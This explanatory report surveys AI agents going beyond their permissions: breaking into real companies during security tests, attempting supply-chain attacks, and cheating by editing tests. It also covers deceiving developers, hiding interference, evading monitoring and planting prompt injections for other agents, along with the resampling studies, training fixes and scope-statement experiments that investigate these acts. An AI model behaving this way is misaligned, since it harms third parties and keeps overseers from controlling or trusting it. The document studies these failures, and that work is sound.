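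Even a more natural test may exaggerate how often agents overstep. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. The agents had to respond to warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in the tests, even though a model that recognises a test has a reason to behave well.

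The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated the purpose of a test. When Hsu and Arnesen told the agent only that it was in a test, this made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose or an incorrect one changed its results substantially, in opposite directions. For example, an agent that mistakes a safety warning for part of a puzzle might ignore a warning that it would respect in real use. OpenAI still considers such tests useful for comparing models, because models that scored better also tended to do better in real use.

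Counting cases in real use has its own problems, according to OpenAI. Users and tasks keep changing, so a difference between two models' rates may come from the work rather than the models. Rare failures can take a long time to appear. A safeguard that blocks an action also prevents OpenAI from learning what the agent would have done next. Because OpenAI studies its own researchers' use of agents, its findings may not apply to other workplaces, such as a sales office.

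Customers usually know even less. Apart from the Replit deletion and Rehberger's demonstration, the cases described here involve agents that the laboratories were testing or using. Zack Korman, who runs the AI security company Embroidery, told ITPro that agents in a firm without good monitoring could be doing unwanted things unnoticed. His company stands to gain from that warning, but the laboratories' late discoveries support it. According to ITPro, Anthropic and OpenAI may be looking into tens of thousands of breaches by their agents, but the rate of breaches can't be calculated without knowing how many tasks those agents performed.

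Korman thinks the risk is low when a person chats with an agent and far higher when someone gives it a long, difficult task and leaves it unattended. If he is right, the average risk across all uses will understate the risk for a company that leaves its agents to work overnight.

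## Why does an agent go beyond what it was allowed to do?

Researchers have proposed four kinds of cause: flaws in how a model weighs evidence and harm, tasks that are broken or wrongly described, training that rewards cheating, and instructions that outsiders plant in what the agent reads. Each has some experimental support, but researchers mostly have to infer which one caused a particular incident.

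### How Anthropic's diagnosis changed

On 30 July, Anthropic first attributed its agents' behavior to an understandable mistake. When Claude's search led to real systems, "it treated them as part of the exercise", according to the company's report, as quoted in Security Affairs' *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*. If that were the full explanation, cutting the internet connection would have completely solved the problem.

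A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still described a failure of operational security but added two failures of alignment. AISI defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including whether it respects its limits. On 9 September, Anthropic gave the two failures their current names and definitions. Biased reasoning is when a model interprets evidence selectively, in ways that favour justifying its actions. Recklessness is a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when this could lead to harm. Anthropic also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on what Claude said they were.

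Those claims came from the model's written reasoning, the text it produces before it acts. This text is useful evidence, but it doesn't always include everything that influences a model. To find out whether the stated belief in a simulation affected what the agents did, Anthropic needed a test that didn't rely on the model's own account.

### Restarting a recorded run

It used a test called resampling. Because the model works at each step from the text of the run so far, researchers can cut off the record at any step, change one detail and let the model continue from there. A model's output varies, so they do this many times and compare the results with restarts from the unedited record. If the agent attacks less often after the edit, the detail probably contributed to the attacks.

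Anthropic first checked whether Claude Mythos 5, the model that published the malicious package, could recognise a real system. It showed each tool output from that run to a separate copy of the model, without the rest of the record. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the run, the model clearly interpreted its evidence as coming from a real system in about 1 per cent of its actions, and described it as part of a simulation in 72 per cent. So the model could recognise evidence of a real system, but something during the run stopped it from doing so.

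Anthropic also asked the model, at many points in the record, whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the agent decided to publish the package, the model acknowledged this possibility in about 88 per cent of its answers. The figure fell to about 15 per cent by the 250th action and was close to zero when the package went online, even though signs that the internet was real had kept accumulating. The model acknowledged possible harm more often when Anthropic described the question as a private note that operators would not read (27 per cent of answers, compared with 13 per cent ordinarily).

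In the restarts, the agent's stated belief had little effect on its behaviour. Just before Mythos 5 committed itself to the package, Anthropic added signs of a real system, such as certificate details, to what the model had read. The share of restarts in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it acted outside the test stayed at about 45 per cent.

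The belief did have some effect. When Anthropic inserted a line stating that the machine was live on the public internet, the agent never published the package by its original route, though in 22 per cent of these restarts it looked for a simulated way to publish it. Mythos 5 therefore stopped when told that the target was real but went ahead when it only had good reason to suspect so, which fits Anthropic's definition of recklessness.

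| Model and situation | Unedited record | More signs of a real target | Plain statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5, about to commit to the package | About 45% act outside the test | About 45% | 0% by the original route, when told the machine is live on the public internet |
| Internal research model, after seeing a real company's name | 94.5% carry on | Not tested here; with a fictitious name, 100% carry on | 0%, when its reasoning opens with a statement that the target is real |
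| Claude Opus 4.7, at a real company's website | About 69% act against the site | About 67% | About 23% with a banner denying access; 0% with a note from the operator |

### Different models, different failures

The internal research model considered whether its environment was real more seriously than Mythos 5 did, and tested this at length. But it interpreted only 31 per cent of its evidence as pointing to a real environment, while a separate copy interpreted 66 per cent of the same evidence that way. When Anthropic replayed this part of the run, the model wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation 75 per cent of the time. It was more candid afterwards and admitted at least some bias whenever Anthropic asked.

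When asked at various points whether the company was real, Claude Opus 4.7 answered yes 89 per cent of the time, so a belief that it was in a simulation explains little of its failure. It also answered 75 per cent of the time that it was authorised to be there, apparently because the company shared a name with its assigned target and could be reached from the exercise. When Anthropic asked who had granted that authorisation, the model admitted every time that it had none. Unprompted, its reasoning questioned ownership or permission in only 1.5 per cent of restarts.

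The effects of the edits on Opus 4.7's behaviour fit this account. A registration record showing that the business was years old made almost no difference, as expected if the model already thought the business was real. A banner denying access cut its activity to about 23 per cent of restarts, and nearly all of those involved only reading. The model seems to have respected a refusal when it met one, but it didn't check beforehand whether it had permission.

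Anthropic has examined the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in less depth and did not restart its run. That model never described its surroundings as simulated. Belief in a simulation can't be the common cause of the four incidents, because two of the four models mostly lacked that belief.

### Why agents rarely stop once they have started

All three models that Anthropic studied in depth became harder to stop the further they had gone. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and measured it in Mythos 5 with a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without the reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped in 90 per cent of restarts when the reminder was the last thing it read before its next step, in 55 per cent when there was one step in between, and in 40 per cent when there were three.

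Anthropic replayed Mythos 5's attempt, during AISI's test, to get malicious code into an open-source project. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that the agent began the attack in 83 per cent of replays, but in only 13 per cent when researchers first edited its notes to warn that it could harm real people. Once the attack was under way, the agent gave it up in only 2 per cent of replays, or 5 per cent when researchers inserted evidence that the developers were real. Anthropic's explanation is that the agent's own progress notes made the plan look already validated.

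According to Kumari, three other models began the attack in 0 to 13 per cent of replays from the same point, so Mythos 5 seems unusually likely to begin it. But those models were continuing a record that Mythos 5 had written, and they might behave differently in a run of their own. Resampling the original model has a similar weakness, because the record up to the restart already contains its earlier missteps, which make another more likely. Resampling is therefore better for showing what keeps an agent going than for estimating how often an agent would start. Anthropic also used language models to grade most of the results and couldn't check them all by hand. It has more confidence in comparisons between edited and unedited records than in any single percentage.

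AISI's own researchers independently reached similar conclusions. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) built simulated copies of the original test. Mythos 5 frequently used invalid reasoning to justify the claim that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

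In the real incident, the agent at one point reasoned that "GitHub is genuinely real", according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, but it still treated the developers on the site as part of the scenario. If it had honestly misjudged its surroundings, it would probably have concluded that the developers were real too once it decided the website was.

None of this proves that the model knew it was causing harm. Anthropic also used tools that try to translate a model's internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the tools detected an internal signal that the surroundings were real. These tools can produce false readings, and Anthropic treats the result as only a weak hint that the model's statements didn't fully reflect its internal state.

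### Tasks with no way out

In at least three of Anthropic's four incidents, the agent was stuck before it went beyond what it was allowed to do. Opus 4.7 had made no progress, the research model's target had shut down, and the early Opus 4.6 had cut off its own target. Anthropic is unsure whether publishing a package was the intended solution to the Mythos 5 task. If it was, the agent was following the designers' plan, but on the internet, which they never meant it to reach.

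To test the effect of being stuck, Anthropic edited the research model's instructions to say that the model could end the task without penalty if it gave a valid reason for thinking that a fault in the environment had made the task impossible. When Anthropic restarted the model from the point where it discovered that its target was gone, it quit within four steps every time. When restarted from its later deliberation about whether the internet was real, it quit within ten steps 40 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that having no way to quit contributed to that incident. The early Opus 4.6 is further evidence, since it tried to quit eight times and couldn't.

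Models respond differently to impossible tasks. Anthropic gave eight of its models ordinary software and data tasks that they could complete only by probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox. Claude Mythos 5.1 never tried to do so, Claude Opus 5 tried in 15 per cent of runs, and Mythos 5 tried in 59 per cent. Anthropic calls Mythos 5 the model most likely to do this, but its chart shows a higher rate, 70 per cent, for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. The differences between models must come from the models themselves, but the test can't show how much the impossibility added, because every task was impossible.

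There is less evidence about false statements. Anthropic had told all its agents that they had no internet access, and its August post suggests that this may have led Claude to doubt whether the systems it saw were real. This is plausible, because an agent that trusts its instructions could explain a working internet connection by concluding that it is simulated. But it is still an inference, because none of the restarts described above removed the false statement to test its effect. Opus 4.7 had received the same statement and still recognised that a real website was real.

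Confusion over names has somewhat better support as an explanation. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models also got internet access by mistake during a test and broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional company. Irregular, the partner that built Anthropic's tests, ran this test too. Because models from two laboratories made the same mistake, the test set-up is an obvious possible cause. A person might also confuse two companies with the same name, but most people would probably look for some sign of permission before downloading the customer list.

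### Training that rewards cheating

An agent's habits come largely from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader can only score what it measures. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites the example of a game-playing program rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right end of the level, so the program learned to run right rather than look for the coin.

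Reward hacking is earning a high score without doing the intended task. For example, a programming agent might alter the tests that check its code. If the grader doesn't notice, training rewards the cheating just as it would honest work. A model that learns to cheat in training may also bypass other limits to get a high score.

Anthropic tested this directly by training a model of its Opus class on 80 real training environments in which a model had cheated during an earlier training run or reviewers had found that cheating was possible. It then placed the model in simulations that drew on AISI's incident and the attack on Hugging Face. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated systems, both internal and external. In other tests, it was willing to tamper with its own reward, satisfy a grader by giving advice on making biological weapons, and repeatedly try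 to get around monitoring so that it could cheat.

Anthropic ran the same cybersecurity simulations on an earlier version of the model, from before this training, and on several publicly available models. None misbehaved as much. The September assessment gives figures for a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, in which the flag could be reached only through other people's systems. A variant of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to reward hack, apparently the same model, carried out the attack in 38 per cent of runs. Eight production models, including the ordinary Opus 4.8, never did.

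This is the most direct evidence about causes in training because it compares one model before and after training. It shows that training a model heavily on cheatable environments can make it attack simulated outsiders. In an ordinary training run, only a fraction of the environments are cheatable. This spring, Anthropic found problems, including reward hacking and broken tasks, in over 10 per cent of its production environments.

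The tests also took place entirely in simulation, with another language model making up the result of every tool call. Anthropic made the break-ins easy because it wanted to measure willingness rather than skill. A model that decides it is in a simulation is correct in these tests, and it may behave differently on real systems. Järviniemi and colleagues argue that evaluators should still count misbehaviour in a simulation as important evidence, even when the model's reasoning mentions that it is simulated. That seems sensible, since Mythos 5 also justified its actions by claiming they were simulated when it was on the real internet.

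But reward hacking can't be the whole explanation. Mythos 5 caused the most widespread of Anthropic's real incidents, although it never attacked in the simplified Hugging Face test. It also did badly in another simulation, modelled on Anthropic's and AISI's incidents, taking a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of 150 runs, compared with 31 per cent for Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably too high, because an automated tester was trying to provoke misbehaviour.

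No one has found where biased reasoning comes from, either. If training had rewarded it, it should have become more common, but Anthropic's automatic graders flagged mild forms of it in 3.4 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes early on and 2.0 per cent late in training. The most common form was an argument that the tests wouldn't check something.

One closer match to the incidents comes from Mythos 5's training. In about 0.025 per cent of episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying that the website or application was not real. The websites were indeed fake, and these cases were concentrated in computer tasks whose intended solution was unavailable. Anthropic suspects that models trained largely in simulations may come to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure, but says it has no definitive root cause.

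*Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, by thezvi, quotes from an earlier Anthropic experiment in which researchers gave a model hints about how to cheat and then trained it on real programming tasks. When the model learned to cheat, it also began to cooperate with bad actors and sabotage research. If the researchers presented cheating as acceptable, the model could still learn to cheat but no longer picked up the other behaviour. The harm may therefore come less from the cheating itself than from the model learning that it can do what it understands to be forbidden.

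### Instructions planted by outsiders

Prompt injection can work even when the task has no flaw, because the model receives the user's request and an outsider's text together. Training can teach a model to give the user's words more weight than an outsider's, but it doesn't guarantee that the model always will. Rehberger's demonstration against Claude Code showed that planted text can still cause an agent to go beyond what it was allowed to do.

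No outsider is known to have planted instructions for the agents in the laboratories' cybersecurity incidents. In AISI's test, according to iTnews, the agent itself hid instructions in its submission to hijack other AI programming assistants that might review the code. An agent that goes beyond its own scope can therefore try to make other people's agents do the same.

Anthropic's restarts also show why this is hard to prevent. The line that kept Mythos 5 from publishing its package and the banner that held back Opus 4.7 were both text that researchers had inserted into a tool's output. Attackers also rely on agents acting on text they read, but use it to make them do things they aren't allowed to do. An agent that ignored everything it read on other people's systems would be safe from planted instructions, but it would also ignore a notice telling it to keep out.

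## How far does training the model help?

A permission check can't distinguish a notice to keep out from an instruction an attacker planted, so developers try to train the model to do so. In most published tests, newer models overstep much less often than older ones, though there are important exceptions. Even a very low rate of overstepping produces failures when agents run often enough.

### What the training consists of

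Developers teach restraint largely through reinforcement learning, which can also teach a model to cheat, depending on what the grader rewards. Suppose a training task resembles the sales manager's request to tidy a customer database. If the grader only counts the remaining duplicates, an agent that deletes old customers without asking scores as well as one that asks first. The developer therefore has to add tasks in which asking or stopping earns the better score, and mark down an agent that finishes by unauthorised means.

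OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes similar training for the model it released in September. OpenAI gave the model many examples of how the company's published rules of conduct apply in real situations, including what common sense means for an agent. It penalised cheating and unauthorised actions wherever they arose in training, and trained the model to follow a confirmation policy, which lists actions, such as purchases, that need the user's approval.

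Training also teaches a model which instructions to prioritise. The developer's instructions outrank the user's, and text that the agent finds in an e-mail or on a web page has no authority. OpenAI trains the model against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that tries to redirect it, so that it learns to resist while still completing the legitimate task. In OpenAI's own tests, resistance to planted instructions rose from 96.23 to 99.79 per cent. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in 8.5 per cent of its scenarios for Astra, compared with 27.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The version of Astra it tested had safeguards enabled, so training may not account for all of the difference.

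### Removing tasks that pay for cheating

Developers also have to find and fix training tasks that reward the wrong behaviour. Anthropic's experiment with cheatable environments showed how much damage such tasks can do if left in training.

In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of Claude Mythos Preview's training. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies, even when nobody had mentioned a reviewer. It was also earning a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic went back to a copy of the model saved before it learned these habits, changed the training environments that had caused them, and resumed training.

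By spring, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. Its automatic tools flagged suspect environments, but a person had to judge each one. Anthropic also found that some runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's written reasoning. Developers try to avoid this because a model can learn to leave signs of bad behaviour out of its reasoning while behaving just as badly.

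In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the software that runs them, set a common specification for tasks and rewards, and asked the staff responsible for each environment to test and fix it. During the freeze, it flagged over 10 per cent of the environments and returned them to training only after they had been repaired and checked again. After the July incidents, it also paused higher-risk environments for several weeks and added a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape. It had to design this classifier so that training would not reward the model for evading it.

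The repairs were incomplete. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. Its automatic tools missed other flaws. Anthropic suspects that the repairs prevented worse incidents and that the remaining flaws contributed to the ones that occurred. Both claims are plausible, but testing either would require training the same model with and without the repairs.

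### What has improved

One of Anthropic's tests measures destructive actions in a simulated production system (one that people depend on for real work). The agent is partway through a task that is hard to finish without side effects, is short of time, and can't reach a person for guidance. Another model simulates the results of its tool calls. To pass, the agent has to investigate the problem and try safe remedies without doing anything destructive or very risky.

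According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, the notes on the Mythos Preview card, the failure rate fell from 25.0 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.2 per cent for Opus 4.6 and 0.8 per cent for Mythos Preview. These totals combine destructive actions with "ineffective" responses, in which the model gave up too early or without looking for a safe alternative. In the card, Anthropic reports rates of 0.3 per cent and 0.5 per cent respectively for Mythos Preview. The totals therefore don't show how much of the improvement came from fewer destructive actions. Anthropic is right to count both, though, because an agent could avoid all destructive actions by refusing every task.

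The low figure also depends on the situation. Mythos Preview's rate was much higher in Anthropic's prefilled programming tests, which replay real coding sessions from just before a destructive action, though it was still about half that of Opus 4.6. Training seems to have improved the model's behavior in both tests, but the model remained unreliable once a session had reached a dangerous point.

OpenAI reports similar gains between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. In one test, an automatic reviewer had just refused an agent's command. Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5 per cent of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, while Astra never did. In another test, the agent ran into a warning or an access error during an office task. Sol looked for a way past it in 64 per cent of runs and Astra in 19 per cent. OpenAI built both tests after it finished training Astra, so the model could not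 have learned the answers during training.

A third set of tests put the models in realistic office software, with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, but always with a safe way to finish the task. Without the confirmation policy in their instructions, Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as a data disclosure or an unauthorised purchase, in 18.8 per cent of cases, and Astra in 3.4 per cent. Adding the policy reduced Sol's rate to 8.0 per cent but Astra's only to 3.0 per cent, which suggests that training had already taught Astra much of what the policy requires.

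OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier agents. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 73 of Sol's replays and 34 of Astra's. Serious misbehaviour was defined as something a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. Astra did worse in one category, searching for credentials more often than Sol.

| Test | Earlier models | Later model |
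|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: destructive or ineffective in a simulated production system | Claude Opus 4.5: 25.0%; Opus 4.6: 8.2% | Claude Mythos Preview: 0.8% |
| OpenAI: tries to get round an automatic reviewer's refusal | GPT-5.6 Sol: 5% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |
| OpenAI: looks for a way past a warning | GPT-5.6 Sol: 64% | GPT-6 Astra: 19% |
| OpenAI: unintended outcome in office software, without the confirmation policy | GPT-5.6 Sol: 18.8% | GPT-6 Astra: 3.4% |
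| OpenAI: serious flag in replayed coding tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol: 0.135% | GPT-6 Astra: 0.063% |
| AISI: completes a simulated supply-chain attack | GPT-5.5: 0%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 6.3% | GPT-6 Astra: 29.2% |

### When a newer model does worse

A supply-chain attack puts malicious code into software that other people will install. After Mythos 5 attempted one on the live internet, AISI built a simulation to see whether other models would do the same. The agent receives a very hard cybersecurity task that earlier attempts have failed to solve, and internet access appears to have been left on by accident. Other language models generate everything the agent finds online, so it can't reach a real system.

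AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, with its cyber classifiers switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Astra also created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. OpenAI's card, published 25 days before AISI's post, gives a lower figure for out-of-scope attacks, 12 per cent (60 of 499 runs). AISI may have changed its test or counting method in between. Clearer instructions about scope made the attacks much rarer but did not eliminate them.

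These results are hard to reconcile with one of OpenAI's own. OpenAI gave both models extremely hard cybersecurity problems and placed a second, easier flag in a system outside their scope. Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4 per cent of runs, and Astra never did. Both tests gave an agent the chance to attack something off limits when its real task was going badly, yet they ranked the two models in opposite order.

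*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Astra's record fits "whack-a-mole" training, which suppresses the failures a developer knows about and leaves the underlying problem in place. The contrast between OpenAI's and AISI's results fits this explanation, because OpenAI designed its test after the Hugging Face incident, while AISI drew on a different kind of attack. But the post also claims that minor flags in the replayed coding tasks were almost as common for Astra as for Sol. OpenAI's card gives rates of 13.62 per cent for Astra and 19.46 per cent for Sol, which makes Astra's rate 30 per cent lower. OpenAI also denies building training tasks to match its test, and the gains in tests built after training suggest that some of what Astra learned carries over to new situations.

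Greater skill could explain part of AISI's result, because a weaker model may start an attack and fail to complete it. Astra might also have attacked because it recognised that it was in a simulation. It often considered that possibility and sometimes spotted mistakes in the simulated results. AISI treats this as the main limitation of its test, though Mythos 5's behaviour on the real internet is a reason not to dismiss the result.

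Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither older model ever did. Nobody was there to answer, and it got an automatic reply saying to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Training an agent to ask is much less useful if nobody is available to approve or refuse the request.

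Other developers' models don't show a steady improvement either. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed 12 models from six developers in a simulated AI laboratory. Each agent's team had overruled its objection to an experiment, and the researchers counted how often the agent then interfered with the experiment without authority. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 interfered in 8 of 20 runs, Opus 4.6 in 13, Opus 4.7 in 2 and Opus 4.8 in 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 interfered in 5 and GPT-5.5 in 7. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 and hid what it had done in 11 of those.

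Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these figures. They developed the scenario by looking for failures in a few of the models, especially Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so another model might fail more often in a slightly different scenario. Twenty runs also leave wide margins of error. Opus 4.7's two cases are consistent with a true rate of about 3 to 30 per cent, and Opus 4.8's five cases with a rate of about 11 to 47 per cent, so the apparent worsening could easily be chance.

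Anthropic's own ratings are also uneven across models. In its card for Mythos 5, Anthropic rated the model's alignment slightly below that of the older Mythos Preview and noted that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 when Anthropic gave both models impossible tasks.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company dropped the plan after internal tests. The model tended to go beyond its authorised scope without checking back, and it was more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests, it did not accurately disclose what it had done.

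Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the problem as a trade-off. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI had made progress against "model laziness", a tendency to slack off when a task becomes difficult, but then had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Customers want an agent that keeps working when a tool returns an error, but the same persistence led Anthropic's agents to submit real forms and get data without paying. A developer can try to train for both persistence and restraint, as Anthropic's test of destructive actions requires, but GPT-6.1 shows that a new version can become more persistent and lose some restraint.

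OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra, in November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the new model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, so thezvi argues that similar scores mean its alignment has worsened. Those signs make the scores less informative, but they don't prove that the model behaves worse in real use.

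### Why rare failures still happen

If an agent has a probability *p* of failing in any one run, it gets through *n* independent runs without failing with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one failure is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. An agent that fails once in 10,000 runs on average has a 63 per cent chance of failing at least once in 10,000 runs.

| Average failure rate | 1,000 runs | 10,000 runs | 100,000 runs |
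|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% |

At the rates in OpenAI's replayed coding tasks, a company that gave Astra 1,000 tasks would have a 47 per cent chance of at least one serious flag, compared with 74 per cent for Sol. Over 10,000 tasks, both chances exceed 99 per cent, but the expected number of flags falls from about 13 with Sol to about 6 with Astra. Halving the rate therefore helps a lot when each failure does modest, repairable damage, but much less when a single failure could destroy the customer database.

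Real failures aren't fully independent, because some tasks are much more dangerous than others and agents can pass discoveries to one another, as OpenAI's agents did before the Hugging Face attack. For the same average failure rate, this clustering makes both a period with no failures and a period with many failures more likely.

It is hard to prove through testing that a model rarely fails. To be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than once in 10,000 runs, a developer needs about 30,000 runs without a failure, and those runs have to resemble real use. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But in 41 to 51 per cent of samples from Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning included a statement that it was being tested. The share depended on how long the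 model was set to reason. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI had tested by July attempted to cheat in at least some of AISI's cybersecurity tests. AISI defines cheating as taking an out-of-scope or prohibited action to reach the goal. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6 per cent of tests.

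### What training can do that a technical limit cannot

A technical limit only covers cases that somebody anticipated. A filter that blocked all forms would have stopped Claude Haiku 4.5 from sending a false tip to the Philadelphia police, but it would also have stopped it from submitting harmless ones. A model with better judgement could have submitted a newsletter form but not the police form, even if nobody had anticipated either.

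An agent that handles correspondence needs permission to send mail, but its credential can't determine whether a particular customer should receive a particular file. That depends on what the file contains and what the user meant. The office tests offer some evidence that training improves this kind of judgement. Without the confirmation policy, unauthorised messages to outsiders fell from 12.9 per cent of cases for Sol to 1.7 per cent for Astra.

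A model's training also continues to affect its behaviour when a customer sets up its permissions badly. This helps explain why OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls alignment "the primary lever" against misaligned behaviour and treats monitoring as an additional layer. OpenAI can train the model that every customer uses, but it doesn't control the customers' databases. But every copy of a model shares the same flaws, while a badly configured credential usually exposes one company.

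Astra's remaining failures show where limiting the agent's access would have been more dependable than training. In one replay, a user asked the agent to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages. In another, the agent was setting up a recurring helper to fix failing code checks. It gave the helper every available permission across its chat, code and task systems and turned off approval for individual actions. Limiting the agent's own access would have kept it from using the key or passing on those permissions.

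## Do written rules hold, for agents and for staff?

A company can write a rule in minutes, without retraining a model or changing its database. But a rule in an agent's prompt or a staff procedure works only if the agent or employee understands it as intended and follows it.

### Instructions and claims

In the prompts for its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic told its agents that they had no internet access. This statement described the test machines, and if it had been true, the agents wouldn't have needed a rule about going online. It was false, so they had a working connection and no rule about using it.

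The instruction "You should not access the internet" applies whether or not the connection works. An agent with this instruction can leave a working connection alone and report it. But if an agent believes it has no connection, it may decide that the internet is simulated, as two of Anthropic's models did.

Anthropic now asks its outside testers to phrase boundaries as instructions rather than as claims about the environment. This is sensible advice, although Anthropic's restarts did not test it. An agent can still ignore an instruction, but anyone who reads the record can see that the agent broke a rule.

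### What to put in a scope statement

Anthropic wants every prompt to state what is in and out of scope, including the targets, the permitted actions and the limits on network use. Because so many agents overstepped when they were stuck, a good scope statement should also cover what to do when the agent can't finish. For the sales manager's database, it might read:

> Work only on the contacts table of the customer database. You may correct misspelt names and merge records that share an e-mail address. Do not delete any other record, change any other table or send data outside the company. If you can't finish within these limits, or aren't sure whether a step is allowed, stop and report what you found. You may leave the task unfinished.

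This defines "tidy" and gives the agent an acceptable way to stop. Permission to stop was enough to make Anthropic's internal research model quit when it found that its target was gone. Anthropic also asks testers to confirm beforehand that a task can be solved in principle, so that fewer agents get stuck.

Even this wording could lose a record, because two people at the same client may share an office e-mail address and have their records merged. The manager could add an exception, but only after noticing the problem. Like a permission list, a scope statement depends on what its writer foresaw, although an agent with good judgement can also apply "if you aren't sure, stop" to cases the writer didn't foresee.

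### Experiments that change the wording

Programming tasks are useful for studying instructions because researchers can change the prompt while keeping the task the same. In 2025, METR reported that OpenAI's o3 and other leading models cheated on its research tasks, for example by altering the clock function to fool the scoring software. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) cites this finding and describes a way to count such cheating exactly.

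The researchers took programming tasks from two existing collections and changed the automatic tests to contradict the written descriptions. For instance, a description might require a function to return 2 while a test required 3. Any program that passed the tests must therefore have violated the description. The agents could read and edit the tests, and they had up to ten attempts.

Zhong and colleagues compared four prompts on tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming problems. All four told the agent not to modify the tests. The loosest also told it to pass all of them. The strictest told it to stop and explain if a test was wrong, and not to shape its code to pass. GPT-5 cheated in 92 per cent of tasks with looser wording and 1 per cent with the strictest. On the original, solvable versions of the tasks, the choice of prompt made no statistically significant difference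 to performance.

The wording mattered much less for tasks from SWE-bench, which involve repairing real software across many files. GPT-5 cheated in 54 per cent of these tasks with strict wording, compared with 66 per cent with looser wording. The two collections of tasks differ in several ways, so the reason is unclear. One possibility is that an instruction becomes less effective as a session grows longer, as Anthropic's reminder about scope did with Mythos 5.

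| Change to the set-up | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict wording, short problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Strict wording, short problems | o3 | Over 85% | 33% |
| Strict wording, real software | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Strict wording, real software | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Working way to stop, real software | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Working way to stop, real software | o3 | 49% | 12% |

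The ban on modifying tests failed in two ways. Claude models mostly broke it outright, and editing the tests made up more than 79 per cent of their cheating on one set of SWE-bench tasks. OpenAI's models more often used methods the ban didn't mention, such as writing a program that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer, which defeated the purpose of the rule without changing the tests. A rule that forbids one method can therefore push an agent towards another, so a scope statement should also explain what the limit is for.

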